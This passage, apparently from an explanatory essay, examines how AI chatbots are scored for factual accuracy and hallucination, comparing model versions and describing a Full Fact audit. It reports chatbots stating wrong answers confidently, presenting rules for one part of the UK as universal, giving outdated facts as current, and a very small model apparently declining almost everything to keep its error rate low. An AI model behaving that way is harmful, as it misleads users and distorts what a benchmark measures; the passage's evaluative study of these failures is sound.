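Fable 5.1 is better if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about half the benefit of a right one, and Carbon is better otherwise. Both models might decline more often if a user said the stakes were high, so the figures at L = 3 and L = 9 reflect their ordinary behaviour rather than the best they can do.

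A low hallucination rate is harder to interpret. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest, at 4%, but it isn't among the top three for net score, so its accuracy can be at most about 48%. It must have declined, or only partly answered, at least about half the questions. We can't tell from the published scores whether this was sound judgment or evasiveness, because they don't include the model's best guesses on the questions it declined. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate as 1%, for a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B. That model gave a wrong answer to only one in a hundred of the questions it failed to get right. A model that knows very little can achieve this by declining almost every question.

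Comparing versions of a model is more informative when the comparison covers both accuracy and errors. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while its accuracy was four points higher. Declining more questions at random would have lowered accuracy, so Astra must have learned more, become better at choosing which questions to decline, or both.

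Anthropic's models moved in the other direction. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% for Claude Fable 5 to 72.6% for Fable 5.1, and accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%. The nine-point rise in hallucination rate corresponds to only about 1.8 more wrong answers per 100 questions, alongside 1.8 more right ones. The two versions tie at a penalty of L = 1, with Fable 5 preferable at higher penalties and Fable 5.1 at lower ones.

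Developers also have some incentive to avoid these errors. Artificial Analysis's overall index combines nine benchmarks, with a weight of 10% on AA-Omniscience accuracy and 5% on avoiding hallucinations. For a model that gets 60% of the questions right and 10% wrong, a guess raises the index only if it is more than about 65% likely to be right. This cut-off varies from model to model because of how the hallucination rate is calculated, but the index is still a clear change from the benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined.

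Short factual questions miss another kind of failure, in which an answer omits the conditions under which it is correct. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff marked repeated answers to 22 questions, including some on voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But several presented rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, and some gave outdated information as current.

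These answers needed more caution, in the form of a specific caveat such as "This applies in England." A general disclaimer such as "I may be wrong" would not have helped the reader. Twenty-two questions are too few to show how common such failures are, but the results show why an audit should include questions whose answers depend on place or date.

Full Fact also found a handful of clear inconsistencies, including one model that abandoned a coherent answer. Asking the same question every day reveals changes that a single test would miss. If a chatbot's answer changes from Sunday to Monday while the facts stay the same, and it sounds equally sure both times, it should have hedged on both days.
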